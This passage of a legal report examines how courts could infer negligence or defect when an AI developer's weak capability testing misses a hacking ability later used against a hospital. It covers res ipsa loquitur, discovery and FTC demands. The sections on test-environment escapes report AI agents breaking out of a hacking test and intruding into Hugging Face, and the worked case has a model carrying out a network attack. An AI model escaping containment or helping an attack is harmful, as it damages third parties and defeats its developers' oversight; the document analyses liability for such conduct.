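The presumption changes the result only if the evidence is evenly balanced, as in Ireland. Sharing the loss would change the result in every row. A claimant with a 40% case would gain, but one with a 60% case would receive £400,000 less, so a rule meant to help claimants would presumably keep the ordinary rule for anyone who can meet it.

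Article 10(4) does not provide for sharing of this kind. Once a court has applied the article's presumptions and heard the developer's rebuttal, the patient recovers everything or nothing. Sharing is attractive when the same uncertainty recurs in many cases. If a developer faces ten claims, each with a 40% chance of being sound, it pays nothing under the ordinary rule, although about four of the claims are probably sound. Under the sharing rule it would pay roughly the correct total, but some of the money would go to people whose claims were unsound.

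In an elicitation dispute, sharing the loss in proportion to probability could reward developers for bad records. A developer whose logs would prove a defect would pay the full £1 million if it kept them, but only half if it deleted them and the judge put the probability of a defect at 50%. Any such mechanism would therefore need an exception for defendants who caused the evidential difficulty themselves, by destroying records or by running a test too weak to produce useful ones.

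### The worked case in England

If the developer also supplied its model in England and the hospital were in Leeds, the new rules would come too late for this patient. The attack happens only months after the university's tests of September 2027, while the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027 and Parliament would then have to pass an Act. She would have to rely on the 1987 Act, if the model is a product at all, or on negligence, where a court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself.

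If the same thing happened after such a reform, the university's score of 24 out of 40 would be her main evidence that the model was capable of the attack. The developer would disclose its forty transcripts of single attempts, which show very little. She could argue that this is an exceptional difficulty, but her expert could test the model again if the developer had kept it. Her case would be much stronger if the developer had retired that version.

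The families could claim for photographs the attacker wiped. The hospital would gain little, because its main loss is revenue, and nothing on the Law Commission's list would let it recover that.

### Objections and the Law Commission's reasons

Lawyers for industry objected before they had seen any detailed proposals. Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* said in December 2025 that the review might lead to rebuttable presumptions. The firm had already told the Law Commission that overly dramatic reforms in claimants' favour would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive for investment and innovation.

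The Law Commission starts from the imbalance in knowledge between manufacturers and the people they injure, which the 1987 Act was supposed to correct. It reads the few reported cases as suggesting that claimants still have significant difficulty proving defect and causation, particularly in technical cases. According to Freshfields, the terms of reference add that AI is opaque even to experts and its own developers. They also list the promotion of innovation as a consideration. The Law Commission argues that clear rules help businesses manage their liability and let insurers price the risk.

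Freshfields' objection has limited force against a presumption reserved for exceptional cases, particularly in a country where the presumption would usually change the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The objection has more force against risk-sharing, which could make a developer pay damages even when the judge thinks its model was probably not defective. The insurance argument also depends on a clear trigger, because an insurer can price a rule that applies when a developer has no test records much more easily than one that applies whenever a judge considers a case exceptional.

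The British government may go further on cyberattacks. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government promised in its budget of 28 October 2026 to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The work will build on the Law Commission's review, but the government has not said whether it is considering compensation claims, legal duties on software companies, or both. Its stated target is insecure technology, which in the worked case means the hospital software that the attacker broke into. A new law might therefore give the hospital a claim against the software's seller without making its claim against the AI developer any easier.

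## Res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction doctrine

In a negligence claim, the hospital in the worked case has to prove that the developer was careless. Courts in common-law countries can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a rule called res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing itself speaks"). American product liability law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine, that lets a court infer a defect. Judges developed both rules long before AI, so a claimant could try either without new legislation.

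### The barrel of flour

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a man in the street. He could not say what had made it fall, and the warehouse owner argued that the man had no case without direct evidence. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, quotes the judge, Chief Baron Pollock, who answered that in some cases "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence". Barrels rarely fall out of warehouses if the staff handle them properly, and a passer-by has no way of knowing what happened inside.

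Two years later, after falling sugar injured another man at a London dock, Chief Justice Erle gave the rule its classic form. The accident must be one that does not ordinarily happen if people take proper care, and the defendant or its staff must have been managing whatever caused it.

Many later courts required the defendant to have "exclusive control", but did not always apply the requirement strictly. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand after it had left the bottler. The California Supreme Court held that the bottler's control at the time of the alleged carelessness was enough, provided she showed that nobody had damaged the bottle since.

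In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan contrasts the exclusive-control version of res ipsa loquitur with a newer one from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and academics. Under the newer version, the question is whether the accident is of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by the class of people to which the defendant belongs. Ramakrishnan thinks this version suits AI better, because knowing who controlled a model does little to show whether its developer was careless.

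### What the inference does in court

An American judge can end a case before it reaches the jury if the claimant has no evidence on an essential point. In most states, res ipsa loquitur prevents this by treating the accident as some evidence of negligence. The jury may then find the defendant negligent but doesn't have to, even if the defendant offers no explanation. Casey reports that nearly every state recognises the rule, though South Carolina is an exception.

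In California, res ipsa loquitur is a presumption that shifts the burden of production. If the developer offered no evidence that it had taken care, the jury would have to find it negligent. If the developer did offer such evidence, the presumption would disappear, but the jury could still infer negligence. Colorado went further and required the defendant to disprove negligence, until its Supreme Court ended the practice in 2014.

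English judges are wary of calling res ipsa loquitur a rule. Bartlett (2024), in *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning*, quotes an appeal judge who called it merely a guide to recognising when a claimant has made out an initial case. In *Thomas v Curley* (2013), a surgeon injured a patient's bile duct during an apparently uncomplicated gallbladder operation, well away from where he was operating. The Court of Appeal held that this called for an explanation, and the patient won, but the court insisted that it had neither reversed the burden of proof nor used res ipsa loquitur. Bartlett considers this mostly a dispute about words, and the label seems unlikely to have changed the result for the patient.

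The rule can also pressure reluctant defendants to say what they know. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or how. The California Supreme Court let him use res ipsa loquitur against everyone responsible for his care, and called on them to explain their conduct. At the later trial, nearly all of them testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found them liable, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1949.

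An outsider to an AI test is in a similar position to Ybarra. *Ybarra* would be most useful if several companies took part in the test, such as the developer and an outside testing firm, and blamed each other. But many American courts have been reluctant to apply it outside medicine. Claimants in the United States can also use pre-trial discovery to get documents and testimony from an unwilling defendant, so they have less need than the plaintiff in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863) for a rule that pressures the defendant to explain what happened.

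### How often careful testing fails

A missed capability is good evidence of carelessness only if careful developers seldom miss one. Suppose that 100 developers each have a model with a dangerous capability, and that 20 of them are careless. The careless ones miss the capability 40% of the time and the careful ones 10% of the time. Eight careless developers (40% of 20) and eight careful ones (10% of 80) therefore miss it. If a court knows only that a developer missed the capability, the probability that the developer was careless is 8 in 16, or 50%. The claimant must show a probability above 50%, and so loses.

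If careful developers miss the capability only 2% of the time, eight careless developers still miss it, but on average only 1.6 careful ones do. The probability that a developer who missed it was careless is then 8 in 9.6, or about 83%, and the claimant wins.

More generally, let *c* be the share of developers who are careless, *a* the rate at which they miss the capability, and *b* the rate at which careful developers miss it. The probability that a developer who missed it was careless is

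*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*).

The table keeps *a* at 40% and varies the other two numbers, all of which are assumptions.

| Share of developers who are careless | Careful ones miss 20% | Careful ones miss 10% | Careful ones miss 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 69% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 95% |

The traditional wording of the rule can mislead a court here. In the first example, careful testing finds the capability nine times out of ten, so an expert could truthfully testify that a miss does not ordinarily happen when a developer takes care. But the miss does not prove carelessness, because careful developers outnumber careless ones four to one, and the careless ones would have to miss the capability more than four times as often to make carelessness the likelier explanation. The Restatement's newer wording is better because it directs the court to the relevant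 question of how often negligence causes such accidents.

### A missed capability in the worked case

Nobody knows these rates for hacking tests. Jurors have a fair idea of how barrels behave, and surgeons can testify about how often an operation goes wrong even when the surgeon is careful, but nobody has comparable experience with elicitation. Google DeepMind and Meta both published scores that later work raised dramatically, but two examples do not establish a rate or show how a more careful developer would have done.

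An expert could begin to fill the gap by retesting, for example, 50 released models whose developers had kept adding attempts until the score stopped rising. If stronger elicitation revealed a missed capability in only one of them, the miss rate for careful developers would be about 2%. The court would still need estimates of how common carelessness is and how often careless developers miss a capability. Those would be harder to get because many developers do not publish their test settings.

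The university's result helps the hospital because it shows that the capability was easy to find. Careful developers are presumably much less likely to miss a capability that common tools and extra attempts can reveal than one that takes a secret method or millions of dollars of extra training to find.

But the hospital may not need res ipsa loquitur to make this argument. Once it has the test settings, its expert can testify directly that running each task once, without tools, was careless. The developer's engineer can reply that this was normal at the time, and the jury can choose between them. Inferring carelessness from the accident is most useful if nobody can establish how the developer ran the test.

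The attacker's involvement is a further obstacle for the hospital. Criminals broke into hospital networks long before AI models could help them, so an attack on a hospital is not by itself evidence that an AI developer was careless. The hospital would have to describe the accident more narrowly, as an attack carried out largely by a publicly available model, and produce evidence that this happened. Under the traditional rule, it would also have to rule out other likely explanations, including the conduct of third parties. The developer would point to the criminal and perhaps to the hospital's own outdated software.

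*Escola* gives the hospital a partial answer. The hospital says the developer was careless during the test, which the developer controlled, just as the bottler controlled the filling of the bottle. The plaintiff in *Escola* also had to show that the bottle had not been damaged after it left the bottler. Similarly, the hospital would have to show that the attacker had not changed the model, for instance by giving a downloaded copy extra training in hacking. That should be easy if the model ran only on the developer's servers. But the hospital would still have no evidence of how often careful developers miss such capabilities.

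Courts have also been cautious about extending the rule to unfamiliar kinds of harm. In *Zurbriggen v. Twin Hill Acquisition Co.*, a dispute over airline employees' uniforms, a federal appeals court applying Illinois law declined to expand it. In *When the Thing Does Not Speak*, Dennis (2026) approves of that decision and describes res ipsa loquitur as a narrow exception to the ordinary rules of evidence. Her description is fair, though she writes for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that favours limits on liability.

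### Proof that better testing would have mattered

Even if a jury infers that the developer tested carelessly, the hospital still has to show that the carelessness led to the attack. In the earlier calculation, there was only about a one-in-three chance that every step linking the weak test to the attack was true.

American courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan gives the example of failure-to-warn claims against manufacturers. A claimant can rarely prove that she would have followed a warning she never received, so some courts presume that she would have. He also cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug and the patient developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the overdose, rather than the drug at its normal dose, had caused the illness. Judge Guido Calabresi held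 that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it.

The hospital could argue that weak testing is negligent because it leads developers to release models that can attack networks, and that such an attack happened. Under *Zuchowicz*, this might be enough to reach a jury without separate proof of each causal link. The developer could still produce evidence that the attacker would have succeeded anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks Calabresi's version may be unusually generous to claimants, although he finds milder forms of the same leniency throughout negligence law.

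This leniency depends on good evidence of carelessness. A hospital that only infers carelessness from the attack is in a weaker position than one that has an internal message in which someone admits the test was too short.

### Escapes from a test environment

Res ipsa loquitur fits better if a model escapes its developer's test environment and damages someone else's computers. This is much closer to a barrel falling from a warehouse than a missed capability is, because the developer chose the task, ran the model and built the barriers around it. The victim had no part in any of this, and there is no outside criminal to blame.

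The calculation may be more favourable too. Suppose again that 20% of developers are careless, and that in a given year 5% of the careless ones and 0.2% of the careful ones let a model escape. If a model escapes, the probability that its developer was careless is then about 86%. Escapes are rare in both groups, but they are 25 times as common among careless developers.

These rates are also guesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and if the same thing happens to several leading developers, a court could conclude either that carelessness is widespread or that careful containment often fails. A developer could rebut the inference by showing, for example, that it had isolated the model properly and that the model had found an unknown flaw in the isolation software. Showing that someone had left an internet connection open would probably strengthen the claimant's case.

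Ramakrishnan points out that product liability does not cover models that escape while a company is using them internally, so a victim would have to rely on negligence. If the victim lost only money, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion, American negligence law often provides no compensation. Res ipsa loquitur cannot change this because it only helps to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts create a new duty of care for such cases, modelled on the federal law against computer intrusion.

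An escape is evidence of poor containment, which is different from poor elicitation but can result from it. A developer that has under-elicited its model may believe the model cannot hack and therefore test it behind weak barriers. The victim would then have a reason to ask for the earlier test results.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the malfunction doctrine. A court may infer that a product was defective when sold, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something else. If a new kettle explodes the first time its owner boils water, she does not have to show which part failed.

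This spares the claimant from proving carelessness, but the court still has to consider how often such incidents happen to products without defects, a calculation similar to the one about careful and careless developers.

The doctrine also depends on the model being a product. Casey reported in 2019 that American courts treated software inside a car as part of the car but had generally refused to apply strict product liability to software defects. That may be changing, since a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead in 2025.

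A bigger problem in the worked case is that the model did what the attacker asked. The patient has the same problem with the EU presumption for obvious malfunctions. Section 3 would better suit a technician who asks the model to check the backups, only for it to shut down the hospital's network. She could ask a court to infer a defect even if no engineer could explain why the model did it.

### The Toyota cases

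Two American cases in October 2013 show how courts handle a software fault that nobody can demonstrate. Both arose from claims that Toyota cars had accelerated on their own.

The first concerned Ida St. John, who was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Columbus, Georgia. Claims Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reports that her grandson continued the lawsuit after her death, which according to the claim was not caused by the crash. She had testified that the car sped up and the brakes did not stop it. Toyota replied that she must have pressed the wrong pedal. It asked a federal court in California to dismiss the case because her side could not identify a precise software defect or produce any physical trace of one.

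The court refused to dismiss the claim that the Toyota's design was defective. Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), a summary of the ruling, explains that under Georgia law a claimant need not identify a specific defect if the evidence shows a malfunction and the product cannot record its own failures. A jury could rely on St. John's testimony, experts' criticisms of the software and reports of similar incidents. The court dismissed the negligence claim because Georgia law did not allow a separate claim for negligent design. The ruling supports the malfunction doctrine's approach to proof, but the court did not apply res ipsa loquitur to Toyota's conduct.

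Later that month, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over another crash. Casey, relying on the law professor David Vladeck, writes that the jury applied res ipsa loquitur because the claimants could not isolate the cause. This seems doubtful, because the jurors had a specific explanation to consider. The claimants' software expert had told them that Toyota's code contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration, though Toyota disputed this. According to Casey, Toyota then moved to settle around 400 related cases.

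In the federal ruling, the court excluded testimony about one bug because the expert could have tested for it and had not. An expert in an elicitation dispute who says that ten attempts would have revealed a model's hacking ability should therefore expect to be asked why she didn't run them, at least if the model is still available.

The court also relied on the fact that the car could not record its own failures. A developer can record every step of a test, and if it has kept the transcripts, a court has less reason to let a claimant rely on inference. If the transcripts show that the model gave up because it lacked a tool, the claimant has direct evidence and does not need the inference.

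### Bartlett's case for using the rule with medical AI

No court appears to have ruled on whether res ipsa loquitur applies to modern AI systems, so the debate is mostly among scholars.

Bartlett considers an AI system that helps doctors in England diagnose patients. If it wrongly advises sending a sick patient home, he thinks the doctor should not usually be liable for following it, because the system may be more accurate than the doctor and cannot explain its advice. He would hold the hospital responsible instead. But the patient would normally have to show that the treatment fell below a reasonable standard, and Bartlett doubts that any suitable standard exists. Human doctors are a poor comparison because they make different kinds of mistakes from AI systems. Comparing one AI system with another doesn't work well either, because two systems that are both 99% accurate may fail on different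 patients.

Res ipsa loquitur would let the patient avoid the comparison. She would argue that hospitals do not ordinarily discharge people in her condition unless somebody has been negligent. Bartlett compares her with a patient under anaesthetic, who also cannot know what went wrong. He argues that the hospital controls the system because it can switch it off. To rebut the inference of negligence, the hospital would have to give a plausible innocent explanation or show that it had taken all reasonable care.

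Bartlett's example of a system that is 99% accurate reveals a weakness in the argument. If a hospital uses such a system carefully for 10,000 patients, it will still misdiagnose about 100 of them. A wrong diagnosis would therefore be poor evidence of negligence unless careless hospitals made far more mistakes. Bartlett partly accepts this. He expects judges to be reluctant to let every misdiagnosed patient succeed, and fears that they will reserve the rule for errors that look indefensible. He also concedes that the rule gives judges a lot of discretion, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

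His proposal would not help much against a developer. He thinks developers are unlikely to owe patients a duty of care in the near future, and that nobody could prove how a self-learning system would have behaved if its developer had been more careful. The second point is weaker in an elicitation dispute, where an expert can often run the same model again with more attempts.

### Proposals in the United States

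Casey is more optimistic, mainly because of self-driving cars. He examined 86 accidents in California between 2014 and 2018 in which a car was driving itself. According to the reports, the car was at fault in only two, and none of the accidents led to a trial. Investigators did not have to read the software because the cars' sensors had recorded what happened. He proposes that if those records show no fault by anyone else, a court should infer that the car was defective or its maker negligent. He acknowledges that no court had formally used res ipsa loquitur this way when he wrote.

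Such an inference suits driving unusually well because people have plenty of experience of how careful drivers behave, and a recording can show that a car swerved for no reason. A record of an attacker's conversation with a model shows what the model did, but not how hard its developer had looked for the ability beforehand. A closer precedent for software in general may be a 1968 decision, cited by Casey, in which a California appeal court applied the rule to an airliner's autopilot. But airlines already had experience of how autopilots normally behaved, and a court would have no such experience to draw on with a new model.

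Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could reach the jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as a breach of clear safety expectations. A court could go further and make the developer prove it had taken care.

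How this would apply to the worked case depends on what the model did. If it ran the commands that shut down the hospital's network, the first definition might cover it, because a human hacker who did the same would be committing a serious crime. If it only explained a technique, the hospital would probably have to rely on the second definition and point to a public promise that the model would refuse such requests. Ramakrishnan is cautious about claims over information that has both good and bad uses, and thinks judges may need to dismiss many of them early.

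He also gives a practical reason for the doctrine that applies strongly to elicitation. Claimants may struggle to find an expert willing to testify against a leading developer. Many independent testers used to work for these companies and may still own shares in them, and their organisations depend on the companies for access to models. A hospital would have a more realistic chance of bringing its claim if it could reach a jury without such a witness.

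The obvious objection is that this amounts to strict liability. If juries treat every harmful output as proof of negligence, careful developers will pay damages as often as careless ones. Ramakrishnan accepts that his doctrine would move negligence closer to strict liability, but the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care. This is a good answer if juries take the defence seriously, but they may not when a developer has to explain a sophisticated testing programme to jurors who already know that the model helped to shut down a hospital.

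Another objection is that claimants who can win without investigating will uncover less about how AI companies behave. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants will still want evidence of serious wrongdoing because it increases the damages they can recover. Families suing OpenAI over suicides, for example, have alleged that it cut short its safety testing to release a model sooner.

Abraham and Sharkey see less need for a special inference. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), they argue that existing law can deal with many of the problems caused by not being able to see inside an AI system. Abraham had been more pessimistic in earlier work on self-driving cars, and Casey criticised that work for overlooking inference. Negligence depends on whether the defendant behaved reasonably, which a court can often decide without knowing how the model reached its output. This argument works well for the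 weak test in the worked case, because the number of attempts and the missing tools are facts about what the developer's staff did. The hospital can prove them without understanding how the model works internally, as long as the records still exist.

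## Discovery and investigative demands in the United States

In the United States, the hospital could get those records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Discovery is broader than disclosure under Article 9 of the EU Directive, but a claimant usually has to persuade a judge first that her claim is plausible. Regulators can demand records without suing.

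### Getting as far as discovery

A federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts the claimant alleges. The developer will usually ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true, disregards bare conclusions, and decides whether what remains makes the claim plausible. The Supreme Court explained in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a claimant does not have to show her claim is probably true, but must allege more than facts merely consistent with wrongdoing.

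Discovery formally opens once the lawyers have met to plan it, sometimes before the judge rules on a motion to dismiss, but many judges postpone discovery until after that ruling. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court wanted to spare defendants the expense of discovery in weak cases, because that expense alone can push them to settle.

This creates a circular problem in elicitation disputes. Suppose the hospital knows only that the published score was 4 out of 40 and that the attacker used the model. It can allege that the developer tested carelessly, but a judge will treat that as a conclusion. The supporting facts (the single attempts and the missing tools) are in records that the hospital may not get unless its complaint survives. Cen and colleagues describe this "Catch-22". The American test is still easier than the EU's in one respect, because the hospital only has to allege facts, whereas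 a claimant under Article 9 must also present evidence.

The university's result would probably get the hospital out of the trap, because it suggests that ordinary methods would have revealed the capability. The developer's reply that the university had six more months of public know-how is much weaker if all the university's tools were available before March 2027, so the hospital should check when each came out. Courts also make some allowance when only one side knows the facts. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York held that claimants may allege facts "on information and belief" if those facts are peculiarly within the defendant's knowledge.

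A claimant can also start with a claim she can support from public information. The patient might allege that the model's safeguards were too weak, which an expert can check by using the public version. If the court accepts that the model is a product and lets the claim proceed, the developer's tests are relevant to it, and she can request them without having alleged that they were careless.

Developers' own reports are another source of facts. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court over the intrusion into Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST took much of its account from a technical report by OpenAI and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. LASST could therefore allege that OpenAI ran hacking tests without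 its usual filters, and that the agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May. LASST also alleges that about 700 agents were involved.

LASST wants an injunction rather than damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a recent California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. LASST complains of poor containment rather than under-elicitation, but the records of those tests would be central if the case reaches discovery. The developer in the worked case published only a score, so the hospital has far fewer public facts to put in a complaint. Requiring complaints to rest on public facts therefore favours developers that publish little.

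A judge can also allow some discovery early, as Judge Edward Davila of the federal court for northern California did in October 2026 in Apple's trade secrets suit against OpenAI and others. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), he granted a limited set of requests for records and let Apple question three people and representatives of two companies. The hospital could make a similarly narrow request for the settings of the 40 runs, particularly if it had reason to fear that the developer would soon delete them.

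### What a claimant can demand

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can seek any unprivileged information relevant to a claim or defence, provided the request is proportionate. The judge weighs the burden of the request against factors such as the amount at stake and each side's access to the information. The access factor helps the hospital, because only the developer has the test records.

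Rule 34 covers documents and data the developer has or controls. The hospital could ask for the 40 transcripts, any unpublished tests and the staff's messages about them. Rule 34 also allows a party to test or sample relevant items, so the hospital could ask to have its own expert run the tasks on the version the developer tested. Judges are wary of letting one party into another's computer systems and would probably insist on a secure connection and agreed limits.

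The hospital has other options that Article 9 does not provide. It can send the developer written questions, which is a simple way to get a list of settings. It can also question the engineers under oath and subpoena an outside testing firm for its notes. The patient could also subpoena the hospital for its security logs.

Developers have good reason to resist requests for staff messages. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), lawyers at BakerHostetler, use hypothetical scenarios in *USA Trends and Developments* to describe how claimants' lawyers could use test data and internal emails to tell jurors that a company put speed before safety. They also warn that jurors may judge old engineering decisions with hindsight. A tester's message that one attempt per task was too few would look terrible after an attack on a hospital, even if she wrote it as a routine suggestion. A judge could reduce this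 problem by ordering disclosure of the test settings and transcripts first, then deciding whether the hospital needs the messages.

### Keeping evidence confidential

The developer can ask for a protective order, which limits who may read the evidence and how they may use it. Judges often allow only outside lawyers and named experts to see trade secrets. A party that later files the evidence in court usually needs stronger reasons to keep it from the public.

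Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, also of the federal court for northern California, applied that stricter test on 3 December 2026. The British Columbia government and survivors of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are suing OpenAI for negligence, and the dispute concerned the ChatGPT conversations of the 18-year-old who killed eight people there. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the conversations kept secret, and that Corley ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions. She excluded passages on weapons and explosives from the release and told the parties to propose a limited way of filing them under seal. A judge could handle hazardous hacking transcripts the same way.

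The ruling may also help the hospital obtain the attacker's exchanges with the model. OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic messages, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT.

### What courts have ordered AI developers to produce

Most of the large discovery orders against OpenAI come from copyright cases. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, reports that on 27 January 2025 a federal judge in northern California ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset.

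The best-known order came from Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan on 7 November 2025. Newspapers suing OpenAI wanted to examine how people use ChatGPT to create text that the newspapers say infringes their copyright. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations in full. The law firm Anderson Kill says the conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude deleted, temporary and business chats.

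OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), in December Wang refused to reconsider because OpenAI had not shown a risk to privacy, given the anonymisation and the protective order. OpenAI had also offered to search the conversations and hand over only those involving the newspapers and the other claimants. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this, and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026.

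On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as well as parts of its president's journal. The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Wang postponed a decision on whether to penalise OpenAI.

The hospital could use these rulings to argue that its own request is modest, although they do not bind other judges and concern conversations with users rather than safety tests. The first order covered 20 million conversations, while the hospital wants forty transcripts that contain nobody's private messages. If the developer offered to select the transcripts it considered relevant, the hospital could cite the rejection of OpenAI's similar offer. The order for logs that predate a filter also supports a request for tests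 of the model without its safeguards.

The lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots are closer to the worked case. Some plaintiffs allege rushed safety testing, including those Tech Justice Law represents in a suit over one user's death, which concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o model. That suit is now part of a group that the MLex summary *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes as 12 wrongful death cases. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) gives them the collective title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". An order for OpenAI's test records in these cases would be a much better precedent for the hospital than any of the copyright orders.

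### If the developer withholds or loses its records

If the developer refuses a proper request, the hospital can ask the court to compel a response under Rule 37. If the developer disobeys that order, the judge may treat the disputed facts as proved, bar the developer from contesting them, or in extreme cases decide the lawsuit against it. Treating specific facts as proved can be more precise than the EU's rebuttable presumption of a defect. For instance, the judge could treat it as proved that the developer made one attempt per task, and the developer could not rebut that fact at trial.

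Rule 37(e) applies to lost electronic records only if the developer should have kept them because it was in a lawsuit or could reasonably expect one, did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the claimant's case, the judge may do what is necessary to cure that harm.

A judge may impose the harshest penalties only after finding that the developer intended to deprive the claimant of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the developer, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or give judgment for the claimant. The committee that drafted the current rule reasoned that a party who destroys evidence on purpose probably expects it to be damaging, but records lost through carelessness could have helped either side.

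The EU presumption for non-disclosure does not require intent, so a developer that has its logs but fails to produce them through incompetence still faces it. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that no longer has its logs can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything.

| What happened to the test logs | US federal court | EU court under the Directive |
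|---|---|---|
| The developer has them but disobeys an order to produce them | May treat the disputed facts as proved | Must presume a defect, subject to rebuttal |
| It deleted them routinely before anyone expected a lawsuit | No penalty under Rule 37(e) | Probably no presumption |
| It carelessly let them disappear after the attack | May cure the harm, for example by letting the jury hear about the loss | Presumption uncertain |
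| It deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit | May tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or give judgment for the claimant | Presumption uncertain, though national rules of evidence may help |

Routine deletion is a serious risk in the worked case. If the developer ran its test in February 2027 and deletes test logs after six months, the logs would be gone by August, before the university published its result. The hospital probably could not use Rule 37(e), because nobody had reason to expect its lawsuit when the logs were deleted.

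### American discovery for European lawsuits

A European claimant may be able to use American discovery without suing in the United States. Section 1782, a federal statute, lets a court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the foreign case need not have started, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. The evidence also need not be obtainable under the foreign country's rules.

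Suppose the developer is based in California and the hospital is in Germany, where it may have no right to the developer's test logs. The hospital could ask a court in California for the logs without having to file an American complaint that survives a motion to dismiss.

The American judge could still refuse. Judges consider whether the foreign court could itself order disclosure of the evidence, which counts against the patient because she can use Article 9, but counts less against the hospital. They also consider whether an applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence, and the developer would accuse the hospital of doing so. The hospital's best reply is that Germany gives it no right to these records but does not forbid it to obtain them.

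### The FTC's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can use a civil investigative demand to require documents, written answers or testimony before it brings a case. Unlike a private plaintiff, it generally does not have to plead a plausible claim before it can obtain this evidence. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

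On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation began that summer. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Individuals at other AI companies have received similar demands.

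Demands about safeguards could well cover capability tests, since developers use those tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In the worked case, the FTC could ask in April 2027 for the settings used to produce the score, long before the hospital had any reason to sue. The FTC could require a written table of every run as well as the existing files.

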